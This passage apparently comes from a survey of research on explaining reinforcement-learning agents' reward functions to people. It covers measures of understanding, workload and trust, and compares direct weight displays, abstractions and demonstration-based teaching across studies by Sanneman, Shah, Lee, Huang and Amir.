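Still, a person could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Someone may know the delivery robot's six weights by heart but predict the wrong turn at the junction because they forgot to count the steps. Someone else may wrongly believe that the robot penalizes mud more than pedestrians, yet predict every route correctly in a town where it never has to choose between the two. A person who has the sign of the pedestrian weight backwards would do well on feature ranking but badly on almost any route through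 a crowd.

Sanneman and colleagues connect these tests with *situation awareness*, a concept from the study of people who operate complex systems. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Ranking the features mostly requires comprehension, while choosing a route also requires projection. In the standard test of situation awareness, people answer questions at several points during a task. In the tests of reward understanding, they answer questions about one fixed scene after the explanation, so these tests cannot show how understanding develops while someone works with an agent.

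### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

In the preference test, as in most studies that ask people to predict an agent's next move, answers are scored only as right or wrong, so the score doesn't show how large a mistake was. At the delivery robot's junction, someone who expects the robot to go straight on is off by one point of reward, while someone who expects it to take a route worth −30 is off by 22 points, but both score zero.

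Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, tried out an alternative that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed the year before. The loss is

value of the agent's chosen action − value of the action the person predicted,

with both values taken from the agent's own estimates. If the agent is indifferent between two moves and happens to pick one, a person who predicted the other loses nothing.

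The 69 participants, none with a background in AI, predicted the moves of a program that played an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe. About half saw the original explanations and the rest saw a redesigned set. Scoring the 17 predictions as right or wrong showed a visible difference between the groups on only one. Scoring them by loss in value showed differences on six, some favoring each group. The redesigned set included a list of the program's five best options for its previous move. In three of the six cases, the game continued along the same lines and the list was a good guide. In the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and participants who had seen the list chose one of its outdated moves significantly more often than those who hadn't. Participants liked the list, and more than a third of those who had it commented on how useful it was.

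Hamid and colleagues identified the six differences by looking at plots, so these differences are suggestive rather than statistically tested. But they revealed a real fault in the explanation that the cruder scoring had mostly hidden.

Best demonstration already gives partial credit of this kind, so the criticism applies less to it than to the preference test. However, both measures weigh a person's mistakes by the agent's own weights, so they can miss mistakes that matter to people. For example, the robot whose cyclist weight was mistyped as −0.5 brushes past a cyclist to save one step, because brushing past loses 0.5 points and the extra step would lose 1. A supervisor who expected it to go round would be wrong by only half a point and would get nearly full marks, despite not knowing that the robot brushes past cyclists, which is the one thing they needed to know.

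Another way to capture degrees of error is to compare whole rankings. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* to tell engineers how well a reward function fits a person's preferences. The person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by total reward, and the coefficient is

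σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)].

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

In the paper's example, a car can drive safely (reward 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of driving safely and a 10% chance of crashing, worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward function therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would not. The four options make six pairs, and the person's ranking matches the reward function's on all but that one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The coefficient alone doesn't show that the mismatch is about whether to risk a crash.

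The coefficient has some advantages over feature ranking. Random answers score zero on average, at least when there are no ties. The coefficient also stays the same when engineers rescale the rewards or add certain hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same conditions. With feature ranking, a person could lose marks for believing in different weights that lead to identical behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues designed the coefficient to judge reward functions, but the same formula could score an explanation if people ranked trajectories as they thought the agent would.

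In their experiment with it, eleven people with experience in reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that must find food and water in a 16-square grid. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and over half of them did no better than chance. One wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function" and guess what will happen. Since specialists struggled to predict behaviour in such a small world, passengers or warehouse workers can hardly be expected to do so from a direct explanation of an agent's reward weights.

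When the screen also showed the coefficient, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, but they could do this by picking the function with the higher number, without understanding the rewards any better. Yet 91% said that the versions with the coefficient improved their understanding, so self-reports evidently can't replace a test of understanding.

### Workload

Mental workload is the relation between the mental resources a task demands and those a person has available. An explanation that is easy to follow at a desk can therefore demand too much of someone who is also driving a forklift.

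Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. On the performance question, a higher number means worse performance, so higher numbers mean more workload on all six questions.

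In the original procedure, people also say which item in each of the 15 possible pairs of these six items contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip this step and take a plain average.

| Item | Rating (0–100) | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 |
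| Effort | 70 | 4 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

For these invented answers, the weighted score is 900/15 = 60 and the plain average is 280/6 = 47. The gap is largely due to physical demand, which is almost always low when the task is to read an explanation but still counts for a sixth of the plain average. The plain average is also less sensitive to mental demand, which matters most here. A 15-point rise in mental demand alone would raise the weighted score by 5 points and the plain average by 2.5.

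Studies use the scale differently, so their numbers are seldom comparable. Muslimani and colleagues used a modified version with ratings from 1 to 7. Average workload was 3.19 with the reward functions alone and 1.96 with the coefficient. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used the plain average of the six answers. Sanneman and colleagues offered 21 options per question. The line they fitted to the workload scores in their colour world starts at 156, so they cannot have used the usual 0–100 total.

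People also use such scales differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 40. This matters little if everyone rates every version of an explanation, but it matters more if each version goes to different people. In the 2026 follow-up, eleven engineers adjusted the eight weights of a simulated moon lander, six with the coefficient and five without it. Those with the coefficient reported about 30% less workload. The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small, a couple of people who habitually rate high or low could account for much of it. Sanneman and colleagues gave each participant two scenarios and allowed for each person's baseline in their combined analysis.

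Self-report is also limited because people answer only once, at the end, so their answers may barely reflect a moment of overload in the middle of an easy task. They also may not separate the effort of reading the explanation from the effort of using it. In the 2023 survey, participants reported how demanding it was to understand the values of the grid squares, but they also had to rank the squares and plan a route, so a hard route could have affected their answers.

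A *secondary task*, such as responding to tones while doing the main task, avoids some of these problems. Any drop in the person's performance on it shows how much capacity the main task is using. However, people seem to have several partly separate pools of mental resources, such as those for seeing and hearing, so the choice of secondary task affects the result. A heat map might interfere badly with watching a video feed but hardly at all with listening for tones. Heart rate, skin measurements and eye movements can track workload from moment to moment without questioning the person, but Sanneman and colleagues, who used only NASA-TLX, note that such methods are more invasive and difficult to use outside a laboratory.

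### Trust and reliance

Studies of trust can measure several different things. *Reported trust* is what people say when asked whether they trust the agent. *Satisfaction* is how much they like an explanation, such as whether they find it clear or helpful. *Team fluency* is how smoothly a person and a robot work together, and Guy Hoffman published a set of scales for rating it in 2019. *Reliance* is what people do, such as leaving a robot to do its job.

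Researchers studying reward explanations have mostly asked people about satisfaction and general impressions. In earlier work that Sanneman and Shah reviewed in 2021, researchers asked whether explanations were helpful and easy to understand, or whether the robot giving them seemed sociable and intelligent. The 2021 proposal contains no measure of trust. In 2023 Sanneman and colleagues adapted seven statements from Hoffman's scales, and participants rated their agreement with each. One was that the grid regions were trustworthy "with respect to the information they communicated". Others were about confidence in the regions' ability to help, satisfaction with one's own performance, willingness to use the regions again, and confusion.

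These statements are about the explanation, not the agent. An engineer could fully trust a table that shows a cyclist weight of −0.5 and refuse to deploy the robot because of it. A good explanation would then have rightly lowered trust in the robot. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, so a trust score means little without a measure of how well the agent behaves.

Some factors can also affect reported trust without affecting reliance. Maehigashi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction*, varied how humanlike a task partner was and how long it took to act, from 1 to 20 seconds. The partner's humanlike qualities affected how much people said they trusted it but not how much they relied on it. Long waits reduced both.

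The experiment in Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (2021) is especially relevant because the explanation was a very short statement of a robot's objective. Sixty people played the video game *Snake* while a small robot drove across a map beside them, and they pressed a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square. Half were also told that the robot "is programmed to avoid" those squares. Each person saw three maps, and the robot made an error on two of them. Rosenthal and Carter measured how actively people played and how often they lost, assuming that someone who trusts a robot will spend less time watching it. They also gave out a questionnaire after each map.

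The explanation made no overall difference to how people played. On the first two maps, though, people who had received it pressed more keys and lost less often, and by the third map the groups were about equal. Those who had the explanation were no slower to report the robot's errors, so their extra attention to the game does not seem to have hurt their monitoring of the robot. The questionnaires did not show the early difference in play, and Rosenthal and Carter conclude that questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect subtle changes in trust.

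The evidence for that is weaker than it seems. The explanation's effect varied significantly from map to map (p = 0.045 for key presses and p = 0.014 for losses), but none of the comparisons on individual maps was significant. The questionnaires were also able to detect some effects. Ratings of trust, confidence and perceived reliability dropped clearly after the robot made an error, although the paper's introduction says the questionnaires failed to register its errors.

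The game may also have measured more than workload. Researchers use secondary tasks, like playing *Snake* while supervising a robot, to measure workload. But people who play more slowly may be watching the robot because they distrust it, or because they find it hard to follow. A one-line explanation could easily help with either, and researchers can't tell from game scores alone which it helped.

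Researchers are re-examining the trust questionnaires. Many of Rosenthal and Carter's questions came from a trust-in-automation scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Wright, Fiore and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory have since run a factor analysis of that scale and reanalysed earlier data on the assumption that it measures two things. If it does, a single total score could hide a change in one of them. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) addresses a related concern, that surveys written for human colleagues or simple automation may not capture trust in teams of people and autonomous agents.

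## What did the direct comparison of explanation types find?

Sanneman and Shah published the main study comparing types of reward explanation, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, in July 2022. They tested a broad range of techniques, measured understanding, workload and subjective ratings, and varied the number of features in the reward function. Direct explanations worked well regardless of the number of features. Abstractions did not produce better understanding than direct explanations, but they did better than the other techniques. In complex settings, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

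### The 2022 results

The experiment grew out of the 2021 plan, which called for four domains, but the finished study had two, according to Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*. One domain involved waypoints, which are intermediate points on a route, and the other was a grid world. The direct explanation was a bar graph of the feature weights. The behaviour-based explanations included a policy summary from a method called Highlights.

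The abstract of Sanneman and Shah's study gives the direction of each result but no effect sizes, so it supports a rough ranking of the explanation types but not an estimate of how much they differ.

Workload was higher and understanding was poorer when reward functions had more features. This is unsurprising, since ranking six features involves comparing fifteen pairs, while ranking three involves only three. The scoring may also explain part of the drop in understanding. Suppose someone can always name the three most important features in the right order, but nothing more. The overlap score from the 2021 plan counts both features and comparisons, so this person would score 1 (6 items out of 6) for a three-feature objective but 0.29 (6 out of 21) for a six-feature one, despite having learned just as much.

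Direct information remained effective at every level of complexity in the experiment, so the length of an explanation did not keep people from understanding it, at least with reward functions of this size. However, workload was higher when people received full or nearly full reward information. Dropping one or two features from a long list apparently doesn't make it much easier to deal with.

Abstractions supported understanding better than every approach except direct information. They were not better than direct information, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they were worse or about equal. In the high-complexity settings, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better subjective ratings. That makes sense, because an abstraction can do little to shorten an objective that is already short. Merging three features into two removes one line and gives the reader a new concept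 to interpret, whereas merging twenty into five removes fifteen lines.

Sanneman and colleagues later wrote that the 2022 abstractions "effectively balanced" workload and understanding. This is fair if it means that abstractions were a good compromise, but readers could take it to mean that they gave the best understanding. Elsewhere in the same paper, they wrote more precisely that abstract information lessened the increase in workload that came with more complex explanations.

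An abstraction also has an advantage over a shortened list because it covers more features, which has little to do with psychology. On the overlap score, someone who perfectly remembers the delivery robot's four-line abstraction gets 19 items out of 21, or 0.90, if the explanation says what each group contains. Someone who perfectly remembers a list of the three largest weights gets 6 items, or 0.29. Any test of which features matter will favour an explanation that mentions all of them, even vaguely. The advantage is real, but an experiment that found it would mostly confirm what the explanations contained.

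### More tasks and more agents

For the 2023 thesis, Sanneman extended the comparison in a series of experiments that varied three kinds of complexity. *Reward complexity* is again the number of features. *Task complexity* is the number of tasks the person has to do at once when the explanation arrives, and *team complexity* is the number of agents that share the work.

A supervisor who is also answering a radio and watching a camera feed may only have time to glance at an explanation, so a four-line explanation may be more useful than a six-line one because they are more likely to read it. Sanneman concluded from the series as a whole that there is a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information and limiting their workload, and that abstractions are a promising way to balance the two, provided that they suit the domain, the context and the user.

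This condition is important in the delivery robot example, where the engineer must catch a cyclist weight mistyped as −0.5. If the explanation merges pedestrians and cyclists into "people", the group's weight becomes the average of −6 and −0.5, or −3.25. That still looks like a substantial penalty, slightly larger than the one for mud, and the engineer may well approve the robot. Merging mud with gravel but keeping pedestrians and cyclists apart would expose the error and still make the explanation a line shorter than the full table. A mechanic who wants to know how much mud the robot will drive through could use the first grouping but not the second, which hides the weight for mud. Users may also read the same label differently. Someone who lives on a cobbled street may assume that "rough ground" includes cobbles, which the robot's reward function ignores.

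The good results for abstractions in 2022 came from particular hand-made abstractions. A designer who knew less about the reward function or the domain might produce groups that do worse than a plain list. In their later experiment with automatic abstractions, Sanneman and colleagues compared abstractions only with one another, not with examples of behaviour.

The conditions also favoured direct explanations. The 2021 plan dealt with linear reward functions whose features people could understand. A bar graph of weights works well for features such as "mud" and "steps", but it would work less well for "aggressiveness", and it can't show an interaction, such as mud that matters only when the robot carries something fragile. Both of the leading explanations in 2022 need nameable features, so the study provides little evidence about agents that lack them.

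A less expected finding was that people gave better subjective assessments to scenarios with more agents than to those with fewer. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. For instance, one robot with six deliveries can make them in 720 orders, but if three robots make two deliveries each, each robot has only two possible orders.

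This result comes from people's ratings of the scenarios, and they may not have understood the agents' reward functions any better. It also depends on how the work is divided. The set of tasks stayed the same as the number of agents grew, so each agent had less to do. If three robots each had a different objective with six weights, a supervisor would have eighteen numbers to learn, and adding robots might make matters worse.

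### Why examples of behaviour did not gain ground

In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah had expected behaviour-based explanations to become relatively more useful as domains became more complex. This was reasonable, because predicting a route from a table of weights takes more arithmetic when there are more features, while a person who watches the robot sees the result.

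The 2022 results do not appear to support this hypothesis. Direct information stayed effective as the number of features grew, and abstraction had particular benefits in complex settings. One possible explanation is that people are worse than expected at inferring an objective from behaviour. Another is that the experiment used unsuitable examples, and there is some reason to suspect this because of how Highlights works.

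Lee describes Highlights as showing demonstrations from the states with the largest difference in value between the best and worst actions. In the notation for action values, it looks for states s where

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

is as large as possible, with the maximum and minimum taken over the available actions a. This finds moments when a mistake would be costly, which makes it a sensible way to summarise what an agent does. It is a poorer way to convey how the agent weighs one thing against another.

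At the junction from the first section, the delivery robot scores −9 for going straight on, because of the mud, and −8 for turning left, a gap of 1. Further along, a pedestrian stands in the way. Passing close takes one step and scores −7, while going round takes three steps and scores −3, a gap of 4. Highlights would select the scene with the pedestrian because its gap is larger.

But each scene gives a viewer only a lower limit on a weight, measured in steps. In both scenes, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid something, so the viewer learns that the penalty is at least 2. The true penalty is 3 for mud and 6 for pedestrians, so the lower limit is off by 1 and 4, respectively. These errors equal the gaps, so in choices of this kind, the larger the gap, the less precisely a viewer can infer the weight. The informative scenes are the close calls, where the gap is small. They look undramatic,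 and Highlights leaves them out.

Highlights is one kind of example-based explanation, and it wasn't designed to teach weights. A bar graph of weights that does better than Highlights therefore might not do better than examples chosen for that purpose.

### A test with better examples

Michael Lee had already developed a way of teaching people a robot's reward function through demonstrations. The 2022 result challenged that approach, so Lee's thesis tests whether a direct explanation would also do better than this method.

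The experiment had 204 online participants, in three groups of 68. The first group received the reward weights as a bar graph with numbers. The second received the full teaching method, in which a program shows demonstrations, tests the person, gives feedback, and adds more demonstrations and tests if the person makes a mistake. The program also keeps an estimate of what the person believes, and uses it to pick demonstrations that the person would not have predicted. The third group received both. The weights stayed on the screen during the test for the groups that received them, so nobody had to memorise them.

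Everyone did this for two games, a simple one with a delivery robot and a harder one with a skateboard. In each game, they predicted the robot's best route in six new environments. Lee scored the answers by *regret*, the reward of the best route minus the reward of the person's route, so lower is better.

| What participants received | Delivery game | Skateboard game |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 |
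| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.32 |

In one of Lee's examples from the delivery game, wrongly driving through mud reduces the reward by 0.64, so people who had only the weights made fairly small errors on average in that game. They did not differ significantly from the group with only demonstrations (p = 0.08), but the group with both did significantly better than they did (p = 0.005). In the skateboard game, people with only the weights had more than three times the regret of either other group, and both differences were significant (p < 0.001).

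This pattern is close to what Sanneman and Shah predicted in 2021, since the advantage of behaviour-based teaching grew in the harder domain. But the two experiments made their domains harder in different ways. Sanneman and Shah added features, whereas Lee used a second game with its own rules and a larger grid, 24 squares instead of 10. A larger grid has many more routes to compare, so a table of weights is harder to use even though it is no longer. Direct explanations may work well with more features but badly with more complicated planning. Neither experiment varied both, so this is only a guess.

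The design of the comparison also favoured the lessons. Participants who were given the weights read one page, then went straight to the questionnaire and the test. The other groups had watched the robot solve several problems and had often practised on problems like those in the test. Some of their advantage may come from familiarity with the game rather than knowledge of its rewards.

Practice with feedback can't be the whole explanation, though. In an earlier experiment with the same two games, Lee gave one group a series of demonstrations that did not adapt to the learner. That group's regret was 0.21 in the delivery game and 0.62 in the skateboard game, still lower than with weights alone. This comparison is across two experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups. These participants, too, had seen the robot in action before the test. A fairer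 direct condition would have included one or two worked examples showing how the weights lead to a route.

Lee also tested only one side of understanding. Predicting routes tests whether people understand the policy, but two of the four tests in the 2021 plan measure whether they know which features matter and how much. Someone with a bar graph can almost read those answers off the bars. People who learn from demonstrations can't, and they may not know the answers even when they predict well. In the earlier experiment, Lee asked participants to guess the weights and checked only whether each had the right sign. Of the 68 people who received the full teaching method, 40 got the signs right in the delivery game and 37 in the skateboard game. The rest got at least one sign wrong, and so misunderstood something basic about the objective, even though the full method produced the most accurate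 predictions in that experiment.

The two studies can therefore both be right. Direct explanations may be best for telling people what an agent values, which is what an engineer looking for a mistyped weight needs. Well-chosen demonstrations may be best for showing people what the agent will do, such as a pedestrian who wants to know which way a robot will turn. But this division rests on two experiments that used different explanations, tests and domains. To confirm it, a single study would have to test every combination of these.

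Participants' usability ratings showed the opposite pattern from their predictions. Those given only the weights rated the usability of the teaching at 3.76 out of 5, against 3.25 for demonstrations and 3.22 for both. The usability questions overlap with workload, since they asked how frustrating, confusing and taxing it was to learn the robot's strategy. But participants answered them before the test, when those with only the weights had read a page and had not yet found out how hard it is to turn weights into a route. This timing may explain some of the apparent conflict with Sanneman and Shah's finding that full information went with higher workload.

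### Other comparisons

A small pilot study also found weaknesses in direct explanations. In *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had people and a robot clear toy ducks and Lego pieces from a virtual table together. The person and the robot chose items at the same time, and if both chose the same one, neither got it. The rewards depended on who picked up what, so the person had to know which items to leave for the robot.

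Some participants had a score sheet with the reward for each item and agent. The others watched demonstrations of easy, medium or hard versions of the task. Those with the score sheet were the worst at identifying the team's strategy from a list, and those who watched the easy version performed the task best. The score sheet's poor result is plausible because a good strategy depends on what two agents do at once, and the sheet lists only what each action is worth. But there were only twelve participants in four groups, so one person's answers could have changed the order. The write-up also reports an impossible mean age of 22.67 for a range of 18 to 21.

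These contrary results are not independent, because Reid Simmons and Henny Admoni of Carnegie Mellon co-wrote the paper by Morris and colleagues and supervised Lee's thesis. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) is a later journal article on the same subject. The Carnegie Mellon group's experiments favour demonstrations, while Sanneman and Shah's favour direct information over examples, but each group used its own version of the explanations. The Carnegie Mellon group had worked on its demonstrations for years and compared them with a simple chart or score sheet. Sanneman and Shah had no comparable method for choosing examples and used an existing one. Neither Lee nor Morris and colleagues tested abstractions, so among these experiments, only those by Sanneman and Shah's group tested whether abstractions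 beat the alternatives.

Comparing single explanation types also leaves out combinations of them. In *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) studied two explanations of a reinforcement-learning agent's preferences. One split the value of each action by reward component. The other, contrastive highlights, adapted ideas from policy summaries to show the trade-offs between the agent's possible actions. People who received both performed significantly better than those who received either one alone.

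Lee's experiment only partly supports this. Adding demonstrations to the weights helped a great deal, but adding weights to the demonstrations reduced regret by only 0.02 on average, which was not significant. Participants given both reported higher focused attention (4.46 out of 5) than those given only demonstrations (4.22) or only weights (4.16). The weights may have added little because the lessons had already taught people enough to predict routes, or because people stopped consulting the weights once they had examples to imitate. A test of whether participants knew the weights might have shown a larger benefit from having both.

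## How much of an objective can people infer from examples of behaviour?

Lee's experiments showed that people can predict a robot's routes well and still get the sign of a weight in its objective wrong. This can happen because quite different objectives often lead to the same behaviour. What people infer depends on which examples they see and whether they draw the conclusions those examples support.

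### What one detour shows

Suppose a robot can reach its destination in 5 steps through a puddle or in 8 steps around it, and it goes around. If it loses 1 point per step and p points for crossing the puddle, the route around scores −8 and the route through scores −5 − p. An observer can infer that p is more than 3 (or exactly 3, if the robot was breaking a tie). But they can't tell a penalty of 4 from a penalty of 400, even after watching the same detour a hundred times.

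Only a different situation can set an upper limit on p. If the way around took 12 steps and the robot went through the puddle, p would have to be less than 7. An example with a 10-step way around would then narrow the range to 3–5 or 5–7, depending on which route the robot took. Each well-chosen example halves the range, so about nine would be enough to find a penalty between 0 and 400 to within one step. It would usually take many more examples if the viewer saw only the puddles the robot happened to meet, because most of them wouldn't narrow the range any further.

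The same reasoning works for any weighted sum of features. If the robot prefers one route to another, then

w·[φ(chosen route) − φ(rejected route)] ≥ 0,

where φ now counts each feature over the whole route. Going around involves no puddles and 8 steps, and going through involves one puddle and 5 steps, so the inequality says that 3 times the step weight minus the puddle weight is at least zero. With a step weight of −1, the puddle weight is −3 or lower.

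Lee and colleagues measure how informative a demonstration is by how many of the possible weights it rules out. Because doubling every weight doesn't change the robot's behaviour, only the direction of the list of weights matters, and with two features the possible directions form a circle. If the viewer also notices that the robot took no needless steps and concludes that steps are penalised, the single detour leaves about 5% of that circle. That 5% still includes both 4 and 400.

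All of this assumes that the viewer knows the robot's objective depends only on puddles and steps. Otherwise, the viewer could think the robot went around because there was a charger on that side.

The simplest way to choose examples is to show the agent's best and worst trajectories, which *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposed as a baseline. The worst one helps a little, because it shows the viewer what the robot was avoiding. But the viewer still can't tell how large the penalty is, because the best and worst routes can be the same under very different penalties. If we add a third route that takes 4 steps through two puddles, the three routes score −8, −9 and −12 with a penalty of 4, and −8, −405 and −804 with a penalty of 400.

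### Choosing examples for a modelled observer

A program can choose better examples if it has a model of how the viewer draws inferences. In the method of Huang and colleagues, the modelled viewer starts with many candidate lists of weights and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each example:

P(w | examples) ∝ P(w) × P(example 1 | w) × P(example 2 | w) × …

The program is given the true weights. It searches a large set of situations for the one where seeing the robot's behaviour would most increase the probability the viewer assigns to those weights. It adds that situation to the lesson as an example and repeats the search, choosing at most ten examples.

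The important choice is P(example | w), which describes how the viewer judges whether a set of weights could have produced what they saw. An ideal viewer would rule out any weights under which another path would have scored even slightly higher. One example of the simulated car in this study was enough for such a viewer to identify the weights, because the car would have driven at least a little differently under every other candidate set. A real person won't notice a difference of a few centimetres, so Huang and colleagues also modelled viewers who rule out weights only when the expected path is clearly different from the observed one, and viewers who consider such weights less likely without ruling them out. They measured the difference between paths by reward, physical distance, or strategy, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it.

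In Huang and colleagues' 2017 experiment, 161 people (after the exclusion of 30 who failed an attention check) watched examples of the car's driving. They then saw six new traffic situations, picked the car's path from four options in each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating and a wrong one scored minus that rating. People did best with examples chosen for a modelled viewer who rules out weights only when the paths are physically far apart. They did better than people who saw examples chosen for the ideal viewer (p = 0.025), but this p-value somewhat overstates the evidence, because the researchers picked this model as the best of five and then tested it on the same data. The number of examples was almost unrelated to performance (r = 0.03).

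A more practical comparison is with examples the car happens to provide. The best lessons scored higher than eight randomly selected situations, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in individual answers. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. In situations where it should merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

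The puddle example can mislead people in the same way. Someone who watches three detours and no crossings may well conclude that the robot never crosses puddles, but the detours show only a lower limit on the penalty. An example of a crossing corrects this overgeneralisation and shows an upper limit.

Huang and colleagues then added examples until each of the car's strategies had appeared at least once. This version did better than random examples (p = 0.049, without correction for the number of comparisons). Otherwise random examples that covered every strategy did not (p = 0.159), so both the selection of examples and the coverage of strategies seem to matter, although the evidence for combining them is weak. The errors suggest that people don't work only from weights. They may copy a rule of behaviour directly, such as "this car merges in front", or decide first which strategy the car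 will use and then consider the details.

### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

A viewer who has seen a three-step detour may expect the robot to make a seven-step detour too. If the penalty is 4, the robot will drive straight through, and the viewer will learn that they had overestimated the penalty. Lee and colleagues' 2022 method looks for surprising demonstrations like this one. It keeps track of the weights the viewer could still believe, samples some of them, and works out the route each would lead the viewer to expect. It then shows the demonstration that would rule out the most weights. The expected route is the *counterfactual*, which the viewer compares with what the robot actually does.

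The usual method in inverse reinforcement learning generates alternatives by changing one action in the robot's route and then letting the robot continue as well as it can. This is computationally efficient, but it can produce routes that no objective would justify, such as one that avoids the mud at first and drives through it later. A person is unlikely to have such a route in mind.

Lee and colleagues compared the two methods with 216 online participants, excluding four as outliers. Each person learned three games from five to seven demonstrations per game, then drew the robot's best route in six new situations. The participants knew which three features mattered in each game and had to infer only their weights. The tests had three levels of difficulty, based on how many of the sets of weights a learner might still believe led to the right answer.

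| Tests | Counterfactual demonstrations | One-action alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% correct | 90% correct |
| Hard | 44% correct | 37% correct |

Both differences were significant but in opposite directions, so the methods did about equally well overall. Participants rated the counterfactual demonstrations as more mentally demanding and replayed them more often. In theory, all the sets of demonstrations eventually conveyed the same amount of information about the weights, so the differences come from how people interpreted them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few demonstrations were too far from what learners expected, which is a reason to mix teaching with tests and feedback, as Lee's later method does.

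The low scores on the hard tests are more relevant to how much people can infer. Participants got most of these tests wrong with either method, even though they knew the features, had only three to weigh, and saw demonstrations that a program had selected for being informative.

Lee and colleagues also tried introducing the features gradually, starting with demonstrations that involved only two of them. This made no measurable difference, perhaps because three features were few enough to take in at once.

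### Moments when a mistake would be costly

In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) instead wanted to help people judge how capable an agent is without watching it for hours. Their algorithm, which Sanneman and Shah used in their 2022 comparison, runs the agent many times and keeps the clips around the most important states. A state's importance is the gap in value between its best and worst actions, as in the formula from the previous section. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This prevents near-identical clips from filling the summary.

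At the puddle, the two actions are worth −8 and −5 − p, so the importance is p − 3, which is 1 for a penalty of 4 and 397 for a penalty of 400. The second robot's summary would almost certainly include the puddle, while the first robot's probably would not. If both summaries included it, the two clips would look the same, because the difference in penalty affects whether the scene is selected but not what it shows.

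The method works well for judging ability. Amir and Amir trained three agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* for different lengths of time and asked 40 people to choose which of two should play for them, with a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with the first clips from a game, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the variant that avoids similar clips helped further when the two agents were close in ability.

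People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary can't tell what it leaves out. The same would apply to someone who sees the robot make one detour and feels sure how heavily its objective penalises water.

These participants knew the game's rules and scoring, so they were judging how well an agent pursued a known objective. Inferring the objective is a different task, and importance does not reliably identify the scenes that would help with it. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that in a small version of *Pac-Man*, the formula selects positions right next to food, where moving away would waste a reward but few viewers would need guidance. Absurd options can also distort the results.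 If the robot could drive into a river at every junction, every junction would look important. Even so, HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, identify high-stakes moments by comparing the best action with the average one, which reduces the influence of a single terrible option. They tested this on 60 people with two simulated driving policies that crashed at similar rates, though the worse one failed in a few simple traffic situations. People saw ten high-stakes moments, a minute of ordinary driving, or random moments. Only those who saw the high-stakes moments were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but not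 significantly. For the method to work, viewers must know the task well enough to notice that the car fails to treat, say, a pedestrian in the road as critical.

### Showing how an agent has changed

Summaries of important moments work less well for comparing agents that behave alike in those moments. *I Don't Think So* (2021) makes this point about HIGHLIGHTS summaries and proposes showing situations where the agents disagree. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) applied a similar idea to one agent before and after a person corrected it. An update can make an agent worse, though people tend to assume that their feedback helped.

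The 280 people in their analysis watched an agent move around a grid, where it scored 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for entering lava and −0.1 per step. They marked actions they disagreed with, and the program then switched to whichever of several ready-trained policies agreed best with their corrections. After each of five updates, people got one of four kinds of information:

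- a notice that the agent had changed, with no demonstration
- the old and new policies side by side on the grid where they had given feedback
- the two policies on a random grid
- the two policies on the grid where their scores differed most

All but the first group then chose whether to keep the new policy. In the first group, the agent adopted every update automatically.

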